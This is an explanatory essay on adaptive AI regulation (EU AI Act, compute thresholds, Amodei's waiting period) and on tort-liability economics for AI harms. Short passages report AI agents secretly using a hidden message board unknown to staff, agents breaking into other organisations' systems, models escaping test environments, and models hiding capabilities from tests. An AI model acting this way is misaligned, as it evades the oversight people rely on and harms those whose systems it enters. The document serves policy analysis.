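A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, but a legislature may need years to change a law, and by then companies may have retired the models the legislators had in mind. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest.

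### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why new technologies are hard to control in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood the other problems, they had built their cities around cars.

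The EU AI Act ran into both halves of the dilemma. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, so a system for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it didn't fit this scheme. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, recount that legislators had to add separate rules for these models, which they could do only because they were still negotiating. Reuel and Undheim think the Act might have been largely ineffective for these models if they had taken off after it became law.

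By then the EU also faced the other half of the dilemma, because millions of people were using chatbots and European governments had developers of their own to protect. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy urged the EU to leave general-purpose models to codes of conduct. The Act still imposed binding duties for those models when it entered into force in August 2024, but it was already starting to become outdated again. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company's role is clear, and that neither assumption suits an agent that plans its own actions.

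Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and making decisions that people can correct later. Supervisors of AI have several ways to try to do this.

| Measure | How it copes with change | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency and incident reporting | Brings out problems that nobody predicted | Staff time, bad publicity, evidence for lawsuits | Companies miss important events, or the definition excludes them |
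| Rules triggered by a tested capability | Apply to any model that reaches the dangerous level, however its developer built it | Skilled testers with early access | The test is out of date, or the model hides what it can do |
| Broad principles, made specific later | Officials can update the details without a new law | Uncertainty for companies, expensive enforcement | The principles stay vague |
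| A voluntary phase that becomes mandatory | Companies and officials learn what works first | Weak protection in the meantime | The mandatory phase never comes |
| Regulatory sandbox | Officials watch a new product in a limited trial | Supervisors' time, some relief from penalties | A small trial misses large-scale dangers |
| Scheduled review and expiry | Lawmakers must look at the rule again | Legislative time, uncertainty about what comes next | A useful rule lapses, or a review changes nothing |
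| A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Slows the change itself | Lost research time and perhaps a lost lead | Research continues with the previous model |

### Incident reporting

People can write a reporting rule without knowing what will go wrong, but they have to decide what counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that existing definitions differ on this.

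The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident only if it has already caused harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider has two days to report such a disruption, ten days for a death, and 15 days in other cases. California's definition of a reportable incident, which New York has adopted, also covers one kind of event before anybody gets hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

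That clause might have applied to the hidden message board that OpenAI's agents used for months in 2026. But OpenAI's employees didn't know about the board, so they couldn't have reported it. Automated monitoring only partly solves this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in the cloud in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A reporting system therefore needs to accept reports from users and outsiders.

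Most near misses fall outside these laws. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of them in AI, although other dangerous industries collect them routinely. American pilots can report theirs to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise a pilot for an honest mistake reported this way. AI companies would probably need similar protection, because without it their lawyers will advise them to write down as little as possible.

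Reporting rules go out of date, though more slowly than most rules. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents today would fall under "other" in a list of incident types based on the AI methods of ten years ago. Updating the list fixes this but makes new figures harder to compare with old ones. Reporting also doesn't protect the first victim of a new kind of failure.

### How a fixed threshold ages

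A rule can protect that first victim only if it applies before the harm. One way to do this is to tie duties to a dangerous capability, as companies' own safety frameworks do. Such a rule covers any model that reaches the danger level, including one built by a method nobody has invented yet. However, it depends on tests, and models may soon become too capable for those tests or learn to recognise them.

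Legislators have mostly used computing power as a substitute for a model's capability, because a developer can estimate computing power before training starts. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order.

These thresholds become outdated because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations to reach would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴, or a ninth as many, after two years. The presumption would then no longer apply to a new model that is just as capable.

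Tripling is close to the measured rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. Their range was five to 14 months, so the model in the example would need between 3.6 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ operations after two years. AI now does a good deal of the research that produces such gains, so the current rate may well be higher.

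Developers can also add capability after training. *Beyond Training* lists four ways to get a powerful model while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power each time the model runs. The last needs no extra training. A model might need only 10²⁴ training operations instead of 10²⁶ if it can try a problem many times, or reason about it for longer, before answering. None of the thresholds *Beyond Training* examined accounts for this.

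Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold as technology improves, though Reuel and Undheim complained that the EU had no way to revise it. They also feared that companies would train models to just below the threshold, but the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

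But it isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold. If the aim is to catch every model that could help build a biological weapon, the threshold must fall as training gets more efficient. If the aim is to catch only the few most advanced models, it must rise, because developers keep spending more on training and ordinary models will soon exceed today's threshold. A regulator can avoid this confusion by using computing power to decide which models to test, and test results to decide what the developer must do. *Beyond Training* supports the first of these steps, calling thresholds useful for initial screening but insufficient by themselves.

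### Principles first: the EU Code of Practice

A legislature can also state a broad principle and let others supply the details. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is a principle, while a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol is a rule. Schuett and colleagues explain that rules are easier to enforce and make clear exactly what companies must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles last longer but take more work to enforce, since somebody has to judge each case.

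Schuett and colleagues would begin mostly with compulsory principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how companies apply them, and add more rules over time. They list their assumptions, which makes the advice easier to dispute. They assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that safety practices are still young, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices and can cope with legal uncertainty. If some of these assumptions are wrong, they think more detailed rules might be better from the start. The advice also depends on close oversight, which an AI Office with a few dozen model testers may struggle to provide.

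The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the main attempt so far to turn principles into detailed measures with the industry's help. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Code sets out how. For example, the Act requires these developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

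Drafting of the Code began in September 2024. Independent experts chaired the work and wrote the text. Almost 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics and civil society groups. After three public drafts, the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the duties began to apply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that follow the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that refuse must show this another way.

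Developers had more influence than their number of participants suggests, because they also had separate workshops with the chairs. Early drafts named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final text requires every signatory to the safety chapter to assess four dangers (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation) and to identify for itself which others apply. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that giving companies so much discretion could weaken the constraints on agents.

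But the same article finds that the Act contains relatively little about people misusing agents, while the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. So industry participation didn't simply weaken the law. It probably helped that independent experts wrote the Code, and that companies faced binding duties in August whether or not they liked it.

### Standards that arrived late

For high-risk systems, the EU relied on Europe's standards bodies to turn the Act's general requirements into technical standards, and that went much worse. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and companies complained that they couldn't prepare for requirements nobody had spelled out.

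In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, and EU governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026, five weeks before the first ones were to take effect. Those will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Someone rejected by a biased hiring system in early 2027 will therefore not have these protections, almost six years after the Commission first proposed them.

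The Code took less than ten months. Its chairs could settle disagreements by choosing the wording, whereas standards committees normally seek consensus among many companies and countries. Companies that don't want the duty have little reason to hurry. The Code also covers far fewer products. Still, a law that relies on industry to write the details should specify what happens if they are late. The Act did let the Commission write substitute specifications. Its limited staff would have made that power difficult to use, but the threat of it might have made the committees work faster.

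### China's revised framework

Chinese officials have made quick revision a principle. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 published in September 2024, called for "agile governance". The committee promised to track how risks evolve and adjust its measures quickly, and it issued version 2.0 a year later. An EU directive or regulation normally takes more than a year to go from proposal to final vote.

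Parts of the first version became outdated just as quickly. It recommended registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had passed "a certain threshold", but did not specify the threshold. The last item on its list of ethical risks was that AI might acquire outside resources or copy itself, which it treated as a future risk. Less than two years later, AI agents from American companies had broken into other organisations' systems.

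TC260 can revise the framework easily because it is guidance, and nobody is fined for ignoring it. But China also makes binding rules quickly. The government published a draft of its generative AI measures in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later. The government didn't need to win a vote in a divided legislature, and companies have less opportunity than in Europe to challenge a rule in court. Debate and appeals are slow partly because they give people a rule would harm a chance to object.

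Revising rules quickly has not ensured that officials correct their mistakes. The 2023 measures treated companies that train models the same as companies that only build apps on them, and critics found the 2026 rules on AI companions unclear in a similar way. Frequent revision helps only if someone collects evidence about what went wrong and has to respond to it. Reuel and Undheim, who favour constant adaptation, list regulatory capture among its risks. Repeated consultations can favour large developers, which can send lawyers to every one when a small charity may manage only the first.

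### Trial periods and expiry dates

Hassabis would keep his 30-day model reviews voluntary until the tests had been shown to work. Starting with voluntary reviews makes sense if companies and officials don't yet know which tests work. The danger is that the reviews never become compulsory, since the companies that volunteered may be content to leave them voluntary. A law could prevent this by setting a date for making them compulsory and requiring the regulator to give public reasons for any delay.

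The companies that ran the voluntary phase will also know the most when legislators start writing compulsory rules, but their involvement in the drafting can look suspicious. Anthropic faced this suspicion in October 2026, after its draft bill leaked. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), safety advocates said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic agreed to revise it.

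A regulatory sandbox is a smaller kind of trial, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision and the regulator learns about the technology before writing general rules. *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a RAND panel that recommended sandboxes to allow innovation while limiting the risk. Under the EU AI Act, authorities won't fine a company for breaking the Act during such a trial if it follows the agreed plan in good faith, but the company must still compensate anyone it harms.

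A regulatory sandbox could work well for a tool that helps a hospital schedule operations, because a trial in one ward resembles later use in 20 wards. It suits frontier models less well, because some of their dangers appear only when millions of people use them, and others may appear during the trial itself. Anthropic's models got out of their test environments in 2026, so a regulator would need to know that its sandbox could contain the system being tested.

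Lawmakers can also schedule reviews of a rule. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year, beginning in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Such reviews cost little and keep the law in force, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations. An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators because the rule lapses if they do nothing, but it can also lapse because they are occupied with an unrelated dispute. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress revived it only in November. For AI, annual reviews look safer for basic protections, while expiry dates make more sense for specific tests or thresholds that will almost certainly be obsolete in a few years.

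### Amodei's waiting period

The measures so far are meant to help the rules keep up with the technology. Dario Amodei would also slow the technology down. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could catch up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation in November. It rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

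Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever a frontier model started training or internal use, as well as at release. Government testers or licensed third parties could block a release or internal training. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors do inside banks. Capability thresholds would stop a developer from training or deploying stronger models until its safety and security had improved to match. The fifth and most unusual part would make a developer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.

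The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. If each model helps produce its successor sooner, people have less time to check each one. A waiting period doesn't require anyone to predict which dangerous capability will appear next, and it doesn't become obsolete when training gets more efficient.

Anthropic has adopted its own, shorter version. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, but safety and security work can continue. It also delayed a major stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) describes the gap between 14 days and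 60 as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the steps to cost the company much.

Estimates of how much the wait would slow AI progress are disputed. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers could keep using the last AI model they had deployed, which was only slightly worse.

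Those figures depend on one model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number of days means little. The reason behind them still seems sound. Any value in waiting comes mainly from the chance to inspect each new model before it shapes the next, and 14 days is very short for that. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 78 days, which would fit within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require but not within Anthropic's own 14.

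A legal waiting period would also need a definition of "significantly more capable". A developer could avoid the wait by releasing several small upgrades, each below the threshold. It could also describe work that makes models more capable as safety research, and only somebody inside the company could tell the difference. The evaluators in Amodei's third proposal might be able to tell, so a waiting period probably makes little sense without them.

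In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes three kinds of measure. These are speed limits like this one, safety gates that a developer must pass before going further, and limits on inputs such as computing power. Input limits are the easiest to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could get around them fairly easily. He would combine all three in sequence.

Politicians have been slow to adopt Amodei's plan. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

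### Binding rules now, or better measurement first

Amodei, Schuett and colleagues, and Reuel and Undheim all want binding requirements soon, and accept that legislators will have to correct those requirements later. Reuel and Undheim would make companies meet minimum standards based on current knowledge, and would improve the standards as knowledge grows. They think voluntary rules can serve as a test bed but aren't sufficient. Collingridge's dilemma is a strong argument for acting soon, because AI companies and their customers become harder to regulate every year that a government waits.

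Others worry more about getting the rules wrong. Some members of the RAND panel warned that overly prescriptive regulation could lock in outdated assumptions about what AI can do. A bad test could do more harm than no test, since it would give a dangerous model official approval while developers worked on raising their scores. Hassabis's voluntary first phase reflects the same caution.

Leicht gives people on both sides a reason to start drafting now. He argues that politicians frightened by a serious incident will use whatever is available, and if nobody has designed a careful measure, they will shut down a laboratory or ban new models. The sudden withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggests he is right. Someone who opposes slowing AI today might still prefer to have a well-designed rule ready.

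Much of the disagreement disappears once people consider each measure separately, because some measures depend on measurement much more than others. Rules that require companies to report break-ins, keep records, protect whistleblowers or let evaluators in don't depend on measuring a model's danger precisely, so the case for waiting is weak. That case is much stronger for a rule that bans a model because of its score on a test.

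Two kinds of evidence would help to decide when to make a pass mark compulsory. Several evaluators could test the same model separately to see whether they reach the same verdict. Researchers could then check, a year or so later, whether the models with the worst results had caused the most serious incidents. A compulsory pass mark would be premature if the evaluators disagree or their verdicts don't predict incidents, but there would be little reason to delay it if the tests do well on both counts.

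How quickly a government can correct a mistake also matters. The EU took seven months just to postpone duties whose standards weren't ready, and companies released several new models in that time. A regulator that could correct a threshold in a few weeks and let affected companies appeal could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

Waiting for better measurement makes sense only if measurement is improving faster than the models. Some evidence suggests it isn't, since METR's hardest software tasks were no longer hard enough to find the limit of what Claude Mythos 5 could do. Researchers also can't check whether test results predict incidents unless companies report them, so even people who would wait for better measurement have a reason to support compulsory reporting now.

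## How responsibility for a fault should be divided: the principles

Some accidents will happen however well governments write the rules, and tort law decides who pays for the harm. Economists mostly study how tort law changes what people do before an accident, and they would divide responsibility so that each party takes the precautions that are worth their cost.

### The Hand formula

The best-known test of whether someone was careful enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, about a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had gone ashore the evening before,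 so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

The barge's owner wanted full compensation from the two companies responsible for the men. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept somebody on board. He wrote that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was at fault if B was less than P multiplied by L.

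Hand put no numbers into the formula. He thought it fair to expect someone on board during working hours in a busy wartime harbour, so the owner and the two companies each had to pay a third of the loss from the sinking. The companies alone had to pay for the collision damage, because someone on board could not have prevented it.

Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it makes more sense to compare a precaution's cost with how much it reduces the expected loss (the probability of the loss multiplied by its size). *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of economic research, describes the aim as minimising the total of spending on care and the harm still expected.

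### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Suppose a business uses an AI assistant that has a 2% chance each year of causing outsiders a $10 million loss. The model's developer could spend $50,000 a year on a fix that would reduce the chance to 1%. The business, as the deployer, could instead spend $20,000 a year checking the assistant's output, which would reduce the chance to 0.8%. Doing both would reduce it to 0.4%. The last column of the table assumes that the same fix protects 50 such deployers, so it costs $1,000 a year for each.

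| Precautions | Yearly chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total cost with one deployer | Total cost per deployer with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer's fix | 1% | $100,000 | $150,000 | $101,000 |
| Deployer's check | 0.8% | $80,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | 0.4% | $40,000 | $110,000 | $61,000 |

With one deployer, the check alone is best. Once the deployer is checking the output, the developer's fix prevents only another $40,000 of expected loss, which is less than its $50,000 cost. But a court that applied the Hand formula to the developer in isolation would wrongly find it negligent for leaving out the fix, because the fix by itself prevents $100,000 of expected loss.

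In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, meaning the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. In the one-deployer case, that is the deployer. Calabresi and Hirschoff later argued that this was a better test than Hand's. Under it, a court would decide which party was better placed to weigh the costs, instead of weighing them itself. This is appealing for AI cases because few judges could estimate what retraining a model would achieve.

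When the fix is shared among 50 deployers, taking both precautions becomes the best option. A court that chose only one party would still pick the deployer, by a margin of $1,000, and would miss a further saving of $39,000 a year per deployer. Shavell points out that the idea of a single cheapest avoider rests on the assumption that either party could prevent the accident alone, which neither can do here. Flaws in AI models will often resemble the 50-deployer case because so many products depend on a few model families.

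The parties may also not know which of them can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) shows that both may then take too little care. Each party's care also protects the other from liability, so each is tempted to rely on the other's precautions. The paper calls this a "tragedy of common safety". A regulator can prevent it by fining anyone who omits a required precaution, whether or not an accident follows.

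That model assumes that the parties can't make an agreement beforehand, but a developer and a large deployer usually can. If the law made the developer liable in the one-deployer case, the developer could pay the deployer $20,000 to do the check and still be much better off. Which company the law holds liable therefore matters less when the two can bargain easily. It matters much more to outsiders, who have no contract with either company and may not know that the assistant exists.

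### Shavell's four tests

A government can also require precautions instead of relying on lawsuits after harm occurs. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four tests for choosing between the two.

The first consideration is who knows more about the risk. If companies know more than officials, liability has an advantage because it lets companies choose their own precautions. This favours liability for much of AI, although developers' knowledge of rare dangers is also limited.

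Regulation also becomes more attractive when a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused, because the threat of a lawsuit then deters it less.

A company may also escape being sued. Someone whom a biased hiring system rejects may never learn why, and investigators may be unable to tell which model helped an attacker. In his later survey, Shavell describes the partial remedy of increasing damages in the cases that do reach court. If companies paid for only one accident in four, courts could make them pay four times the harm. But that wouldn't help much if a company couldn't afford even the original amount.

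The fourth test is what each system costs to run. Courts spend money on a case only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator must supervise careful companies as well as careless ones. Liability can therefore be much cheaper when accidents are rare. However, a lawsuit over a complicated AI system could require months of expert evidence, while an official can quickly check whether a company has filed a required report.

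The tests lead to different conclusions for different harms. Liability looks suitable when a shop's assistant leaks a customer's address, since the customer can probably identify the shop and the shop can probably pay. A catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer needs regulation. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both is generally better, because regulators lack information and some companies aren't sued or can't pay. Obeying a regulation therefore shouldn't automatically protect a company from being sued. Otherwise, a developer that knew of a danger the regulator had missed would have less reason to deal with it.

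### When the harm is more than a company can pay

Suppose each of the 50 deployers in the earlier case must pay for any loss its assistant causes, however careful the deployer was. One of them owns only $1 million, so it can't pay more than that.

With the developer's fix in place, the check would reduce the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.4% and the deployer's expected payment from $10,000 to $4,000. The check costs $20,000 and would save the deployer only $6,000, so the deployer skips it. Outsiders lose protection worth $60,000 a year, even though the law has made the deployer responsible and the deployer could have provided that protection cheaply.

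Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can't make it pay in full. This deployer would need about $3.3 million in assets before the check saved it money. Without the developer's fix, it would need only about $1.7 million, because the check would then prevent more accidents. So when a developer makes its model safer, some deployers may become less careful. Even so, the fix alone lowers the total cost per deployer from $200,000 with no precautions to $101,000.

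Companies do seem to behave this way. Trout cites studies of environmental liability that found strong evidence of this, and one that found compulsory insurance can help. A law could also require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they deploy a risky system, but Shavell warns that this may exclude small firms whose products are worth the risk.

The government could also charge the deployer each year, in advance, for its expected harm. The charge would be $100,000 without the check and $40,000 with it, so the deployer would save money by spending $20,000 on the check. A company with $1 million could pay this charge, although it couldn't pay $10 million after an accident. But someone would have to estimate the probability of the accident, which is hard for an ordinary assistant and much harder for a frontier model.

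Rich developers face the same problem on a larger scale. No AI company could pay for a pandemic.

### What each liability rule makes people do

Under negligence, a party pays only if the court thinks it should have taken more care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Joint liability lets a victim collect the full amount from any liable party, which can then try to recover the others' shares. Apportionment gives each party a share of the loss, for example according to its fault. Negligence and strict liability determine who is liable, and joint liability and apportionment determine how the loss is divided, so courts can combine them.

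| Rule | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Takes the precautions a court is likely to check; has little reason to limit how widely people use the model | Much the same | Has a reason to be careful, because careful companies don't pay |
| Strict liability | Also takes precautions that a court couldn't see, and considers whether to release the model at all | Much the same, if it can pay | Has less reason to be careful, unless carelessness reduces the compensation |
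| Joint liability | Has a reason to supervise deployers that can't pay | Has less to fear if the victim can collect from a richer developer | Has a better chance of full compensation |
| Apportionment | Takes care if its expected share is large enough | Takes care if its expected share is large enough | Has a reason to be careful if a court can assign the user a share |

If one company causes the harm and can pay for it, negligence and strict liability should in theory lead it to take the same care. Under strict liability, the company bears the cost of both its care and the harm, so it looks for the combination with the lowest total cost. Under negligence, it takes the required care to avoid paying damages.

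A court can see only some of the care a developer takes. It can find out whether the developer ran a test, but it can't easily tell how seriously the staff took the results. Strict liability gives the developer a reason both to run the test and to take the results seriously. A court applying strict liability also doesn't have to decide how much care was reasonable, although it must still decide who caused the harm and how large it was.

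The rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow. Even with both precautions in the example, $40,000 of expected harm remains each year. Suppose the assistant is worth $30,000 a year to a deployer that can pay for any loss. Under negligence, the deployer pays only the $21,000 for the two precautions, so it keeps using the assistant, even though the precautions and remaining harm cost society $61,000. Under strict liability, the deployer would bear the full $61,000, so it would stop using the assistant.

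Dividing the loss weakens strict liability, because each party pays for all of its own care but gets only part of the benefit. Shavell shows that two strictly liable companies acting independently won't both take the ideal amount of care. The problem is smaller when precautions are all-or-nothing. If the deployer in the 50-deployer case can pay, it will do the check as long as it bears more than a third of the loss. The fix is worthwhile for the developer if it bears more than just 2.5%. A court could therefore get the shares quite wrong without changing what either company does.

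A negligence rule can give a stronger incentive, because a company that is the only careless one pays for everything. It helps somewhat even with a poor deployer. If the check would free the deployer from all liability, it would save the deployer $10,000 instead of $6,000. That still isn't enough when the deployer owns $1 million, but the saving would be enough if the deployer owned a little more than $2 million.

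Joint liability does more for victims of companies that can't pay. In the barge case, the law let the tug's owner limit what it paid, and the other company would have to cover any shortfall. Similarly, a jointly liable developer might have to pay the $9 million that the poor deployer couldn't. The check would then save the developer $54,000 a year on average, so the developer would have good reason to make the check a condition of using its model, or even pay for it.

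That would turn developers into supervisors of their customers, which is useful when developers know more about the risks than their customers do. But it would lead to more lawsuits, and developers might refuse to serve small businesses or demand intrusive access to their systems.

Dividing responsibility by fault affects incentives only when at least two parties are negligent. If courts set the right standards and everyone meets them, there is no fault to divide. Courts and companies will probably make many mistakes with AI, so how responsibility is divided will matter.

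A court can also divide a loss according to how likely each party is to have caused it. Suppose many businesses suffer similar losses, and the evidence in each case suggests a 40% chance that the model caused the loss and a 60% chance that the deployer's settings did. If courts hold a party liable only when it more probably than not caused the harm, the developer never pays and has no reason to repair the model. Having to pay 40% of each loss would give it one. This approach works only if courts can estimate such percentages, which requires good records from both the developer and the deployer.

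Users complicate all of these rules because they may both contribute to an accident and be harmed by it. Courts can discourage carelessness by refusing or reducing compensation for a user who ignored an obvious danger. They shouldn't do so when the user couldn't have spotted the fault, as with the patient asking a chatbot about a dose. Shavell gives another reason to put the cost on companies when customers underestimate a product's risks. Under strict liability, the price includes the expected harm, so the danger affects how much customers buy even if they don't know about it.

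### Strict liability for catastrophes

The case for strict developer liability is strongest for catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Courts would have trouble deciding what reasonable care means for a frontier model while safety practices are still changing. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Negligence generally covers only foreseeable risks, so victims of a completely new kind of failure might get nothing. Excusing developers for unforeseen failures would also give them less reason to investigate what could go wrong.

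The developer's most important decision may be whether to train or release the model at all, and strict liability gives it a reason to reconsider that decision, whereas negligence gives it little. The usual worry that compensation makes victims careless hardly applies, since strangers can do little to protect themselves from an escaped AI agent. Trout adds that strict liability works better with insurance because companies have fewer ways to argue that they shouldn't pay.

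Strict liability can't deal with losses too large for any developer to pay, so it would need compulsory insurance or regulation alongside it. Insurance might still cover only part of the largest losses.

Opponents also worry that liability discourages innovation. A developer might have to pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit when, for example, the model helps researchers find a new medicine. It might therefore hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that court errors make this worse, because unpredictable lawsuits discourage companies from innovating or entering a market. They suggest that society may do better to gather information about firms' risks in advance and set safety standards. This is a serious argument against relying on courts, but it supports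 regulating developers more than it supports leaving them alone. According to Trout, the evidence on how liability affects innovation is also mixed.

Developers of open-weight models have a different objection. After publishing the weights, a developer can't install a fix on other people's copies, monitor how people use them or cut off a dangerous user. It may also earn nothing from a download, in which case it can't cover the cost of accidents by charging more.

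Norhashim's *Responsibility for AI* reports that participants in the Singapore discussion compared open-source developers to universities, which aren't responsible for what their graduates do. They also considered whether a developer was more like a supplier of raw materials or a manufacturer of components. There is more reason to hold a component maker responsible, because it makes important design choices and may be the only one who knows about a defect. Publishing a model's weights lets others inspect it, so the developer is less likely to be the only one who knows about a defect.

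It seems fair to reduce the developer's liability when somebody else has removed the safeguards or retrained the model. But a complete exemption would be hard to defend, because the developer chose to make a release it couldn't undo, and companies shouldn't be able to avoid responsibility by giving up control. A reasonable compromise would hold the developer liable for dangers that good tests before release would have found, including tests of how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

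A person who deliberately uses a model to build a weapon is clearly the main wrongdoer, and developers object to paying for someone else's crime. But the attacker probably can't pay, and the police may never find him. The developer may be the only party with both the money and some power to prevent the attack. Shavell gives similar reasons for sometimes making a parent or an employer pay for harm caused by someone under their control.

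A developer has much less control over a customer than an employer has over an employee. It often can't distinguish an attacker from a student, and heavy liability could lead it to block useful questions about biology. A negligence standard therefore seems better suited to cases of misuse, since a court can consider whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. The argument for strict liability is stronger when an AI system causes a catastrophe that nobody intended.

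### Which disagreements are about values?

People who accept the figures in the worked example and want to keep the total cost down should agree that the 50 deployers and the developer ought to take both precautions. A 0.4% chance of the $10 million loss would remain, and they could still disagree about who should bear it. Under negligence, the victims bear the loss if both companies were careful, whereas under strict liability the companies do. The two rules can produce the same precautions, so this disagreement is largely about fairness.

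Some philosophers of law reject the aim itself. Coleman (2005) explains in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* that Calabresi changed the question from whether one person should compensate another to what society should do about accidents and their costs. Tort law could instead be about wrongs or the violation of rights. On that view, a developer that wronged somebody might owe compensation even if the deployer could have prevented the harm more cheaply.

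Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, bases liability on how much risk the parties impose on each other. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, but a frontier developer can endanger millions of people who pose no comparable danger to it. This principle therefore seems to support strict liability without calculating total costs. Even if those people also benefit from AI, many of them never chose to accept the risk in exchange.

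Values also affect what people count as a loss, so more data won't settle how much a person's life should count. Shavell notes that damages for a death tend to depend on the income the person would have earned, so they are low for children and old people. A company could then spend too little on protecting them and still not be negligent under the Hand formula.

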